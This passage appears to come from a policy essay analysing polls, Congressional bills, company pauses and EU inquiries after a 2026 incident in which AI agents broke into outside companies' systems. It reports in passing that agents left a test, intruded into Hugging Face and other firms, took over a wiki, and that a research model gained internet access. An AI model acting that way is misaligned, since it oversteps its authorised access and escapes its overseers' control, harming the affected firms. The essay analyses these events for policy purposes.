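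But Gwern's conclusion that there will be no warning shots goes too far. The circularity disappears if people write down in advance which observations would change their minds. A government could announce that if an agent enters an outside company's systems without being told to, the developer must stop similar tests until somebody independent has reviewed them. Critics could still argue about what the incident meant, but the first response would not depend on who won the argument.

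Reactions to the break-in partly support both sides. Many participants first heard about it in Engagious' focus groups and were horrified. This fits the pessimists' claim that events need someone to interpret them, but it also suggests that the interpretation can come later.

*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote in September that recent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage agents could do. The two senators had already introduced their AI safety bill in 2025, so if the incidents removed any doubts, they were probably those of other people.

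### Two kinds of distrust

Many Americans distrust both companies and government. Distrust of companies should increase support for rules, because people who don't expect a company to behave well on its own have more reason to want it regulated. But people who distrust government should be less confident that the rules will work.

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan and colleagues found evidence that the first effect is often stronger. Countries where people trust one another less tend to regulate business more, and people in those countries wanted more government intervention even when they thought the government was corrupt. They may prefer a corrupt inspector to none if they fear that an uninspected company would poison its customers. Comparing countries can't prove that distrust causes the demand for regulation, though, and Aghion and colleagues argued that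 heavy regulation can also keep trust low.

Marc Hetherington's *Why Trust Matters* (2005) argues that distrust of government reduces Americans' support for a policy mainly when the policy asks them to make sacrifices for someone else's benefit. AI companies would bear most of the visible cost of a testing rule, so distrust should reduce support for that rule less than for a new tax. Support could fall if voters came to believe that the rule would put them out of work or let China get ahead.

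In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 77 percent wanted the companies to stop or slow the development of powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. At least 51 percent therefore gave both answers. The overlap would be about 57 percent even if the two opinions were unrelated, so these totals can't show that one opinion leads to the other.

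Hendrix collected that poll and four other national polls from 2026, by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, AP-NORC, and The Economist with YouGov.

| Poll | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | AI companies should stop or slow research and development | 55% | 68% | 41% |
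| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | Companies should stop or slow powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% |

Concern rose by 12 points between the first row, in January, and the last, but question wording alone could account for the whole rise, so it may not be due to the summer's incidents. The four autumn polls all took place within three weeks, yet their results differ by as much as 22 points. Fox News asked about the use of AI, and The Economist asked about its advance.

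The widest gap, between the CBS News and Quinnipiac polls, probably has to do with safety checks. Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to stop and a condition for starting again, while CBS News asked only about speed. If that explains the gap, many Americans care more about having someone check AI systems than about slowing AI down, and a law requiring evaluations would meet more of the public demand than a general slowdown.

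Demand for regulation was also high before the break-in. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Most of those who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little about AI answered before they could have known of OpenAI's role. The incident can't have created this majority, though it may have made some of those people care more.

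The clearest change is in the gap between Democrats and Republicans, which grew from 10 points in January to between 22 and 27 points in the autumn polls. Democrats account for most of the increase, because concern among Republicans was 54 percent in January and between 54 and 59 percent in the two later polls with similar questions. By then President Trump had rejected a slowdown and Democratic candidates were attacking him for it, so some of the gap may reflect party loyalty as much as opinions about AI.

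### What Washington did

Two days after OpenAI admitted its role, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the sponsors cited the break-in. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown in an emergency. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

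However, the bill as introduced would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others. The break-in began in a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. OpenAI could have stopped the test after the early alerts, so a law aimed at this incident would have dealt with monitoring and the decision to stop a test.

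The sponsors could fairly reply that a law should prepare for the next emergency, which may involve a released model that nobody can easily switch off. That is a good argument for a shutdown requirement, but the break-in supports it less than the bill's timing suggests. The bill also gives a federal department broad discretion, which may be hard to defend to voters who distrust the government. Anthropic's experience with the June export controls shows that an official order can have effects beyond what its wording requires.

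Lawmakers had other proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on their bill for a federal programme to evaluate advanced AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had proposed the FRONTIER Act, developed from a draft they published in June. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding new obligations on audits, transparency and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws, though Broadband Breakfast reported later that month that the bill's text did not yet include this change. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, planned a kill-switch bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

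None of these proposals had a clear route to a vote. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president opposed regulation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone a long recess until the House passed safeguards. Johnson warned against smothering innovation and signalled that the House would not act before the election. In mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms. By late September, the only measure with a plausible chance concerned AI's effect on electricity bills, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called even that relatively toothless.

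This is close to what Kingdon's theory predicts. Lawmakers had a problem and more than enough draft solutions, but the people who controlled the agenda did not want to act.

Trump's argument was partly about competition. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", though he added that the government could set some guardrails. In a post on 14 September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Like an admission of fault, a request for rules that would hurt the person asking is normally good evidence of sincerity, but it is weaker evidence if the rules would hurt smaller rivals more. Whether or not the executives are sincere, the evidence from the break-in doesn't depend on their word alone.

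### Companies, voters and Brussels

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice. Axios reported that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. That incident prompted the second pause, but the company might have been slower to stop if it had not spent the summer explaining an earlier escape.

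A short pause is a sensible response while the cause is unknown, because the company can reverse it and use the time to investigate. But it is voluntary, so a company could decide differently when a competitor is about to release a better model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to moderate its pace. A general slowdown would remove some of the competitive pressure, but no company can impose one on its competitors.

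In November, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) wrote in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the campaign's headline issue but that the elections could still be a turning point for the industry. That judgement fits the evidence, since voters angry about prices and voters worried about AI agents could both have helped elect a Congress more willing to regulate AI. On 18 November, House Democrats chose Lieu for their fourth-highest post. He wanted his bill to pass before the new Congress meets in January, but it was still in committee in late November.

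The European Commission was further along because it already had a law to use, the AI Act, which the EU had adopted in 2024, before anyone knew what the first widely known incident would be. Constantin reported that the Commission's AI Office was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in October. By 6 December, according to Stanciuc, the Commission was considering formal probes over the agents' intrusions into Hugging Face and three other firms, with fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales. If lawyers persuade a court that the Act doesn't cover research models, the Commission will have acted quickly without the authority it needs.

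### What the break-in caused

An event that follows the break-in may be unrelated to it. The evidence for a causal link is stronger if the people who acted cited the incident and had not already planned to act, and if no other recent event explains their decision equally well.

| Response | Evidence of a link to the break-in | Other likely causes | Likely role of the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's bill | Came two days after OpenAI's announcement; sponsors cited the break-in | Both may have wanted such a law already | Large for the timing |
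| Hawley and Blumenthal's push for a vote | Their letter cites incidents involving agents | A bill from 2025; public warnings by AI company employees | Moderate |
| FRONTIER Act | No direct evidence | A draft from June | Small |
| Trump's rejection of a slowdown | He was answering calls for a slower pace | Competition with China; earlier opposition to regulation | Small and indirect |
| OpenAI's September pause | It followed another failure to contain a model | The new failure itself | Uncertain |
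| The Democrats' victory | No direct evidence | Everything else in a national election | Probably very small |
| The Commission's inquiry | The intrusions are its subject | Similar incidents at Anthropic | Large |

The employees' warnings are the hardest rival cause to rule out. Solender dates several new bipartisan efforts to the week after current and former staff of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks. But those warnings came soon after journalists revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki. The employees and the lawmakers may both have been reacting to the same series of incidents. If the break-in had been the only incident, Congress might well have lost interest by September.

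By Maor's definition, Congress underreacted by passing no new law only if the risk was higher than people had thought and it rejected a measure worth its cost. The case for calling this underreaction is strongest if the rejected measure was cheap. Suppose a federal law went further than the state reporting laws by requiring developers to preserve their agents' records and admit independent investigators after a serious incident, at a hypothetical cost of $50 million a year. Even if the chance of a $100 billion disaster is only 1 percent a year, the law would pay for itself by removing 5 percent of that risk. It would also be useful whichever of the six explanations was right, because investigators could use the records to tell them apart.

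Companies could object that investigators might leak their secrets or that a vague definition of "serious" would create too much paperwork for everyone. Both objections are reasons to draft the law carefully. People who think the break-in was a stunt have as much reason to want those records opened as people who think it was a step toward losing control of AI.
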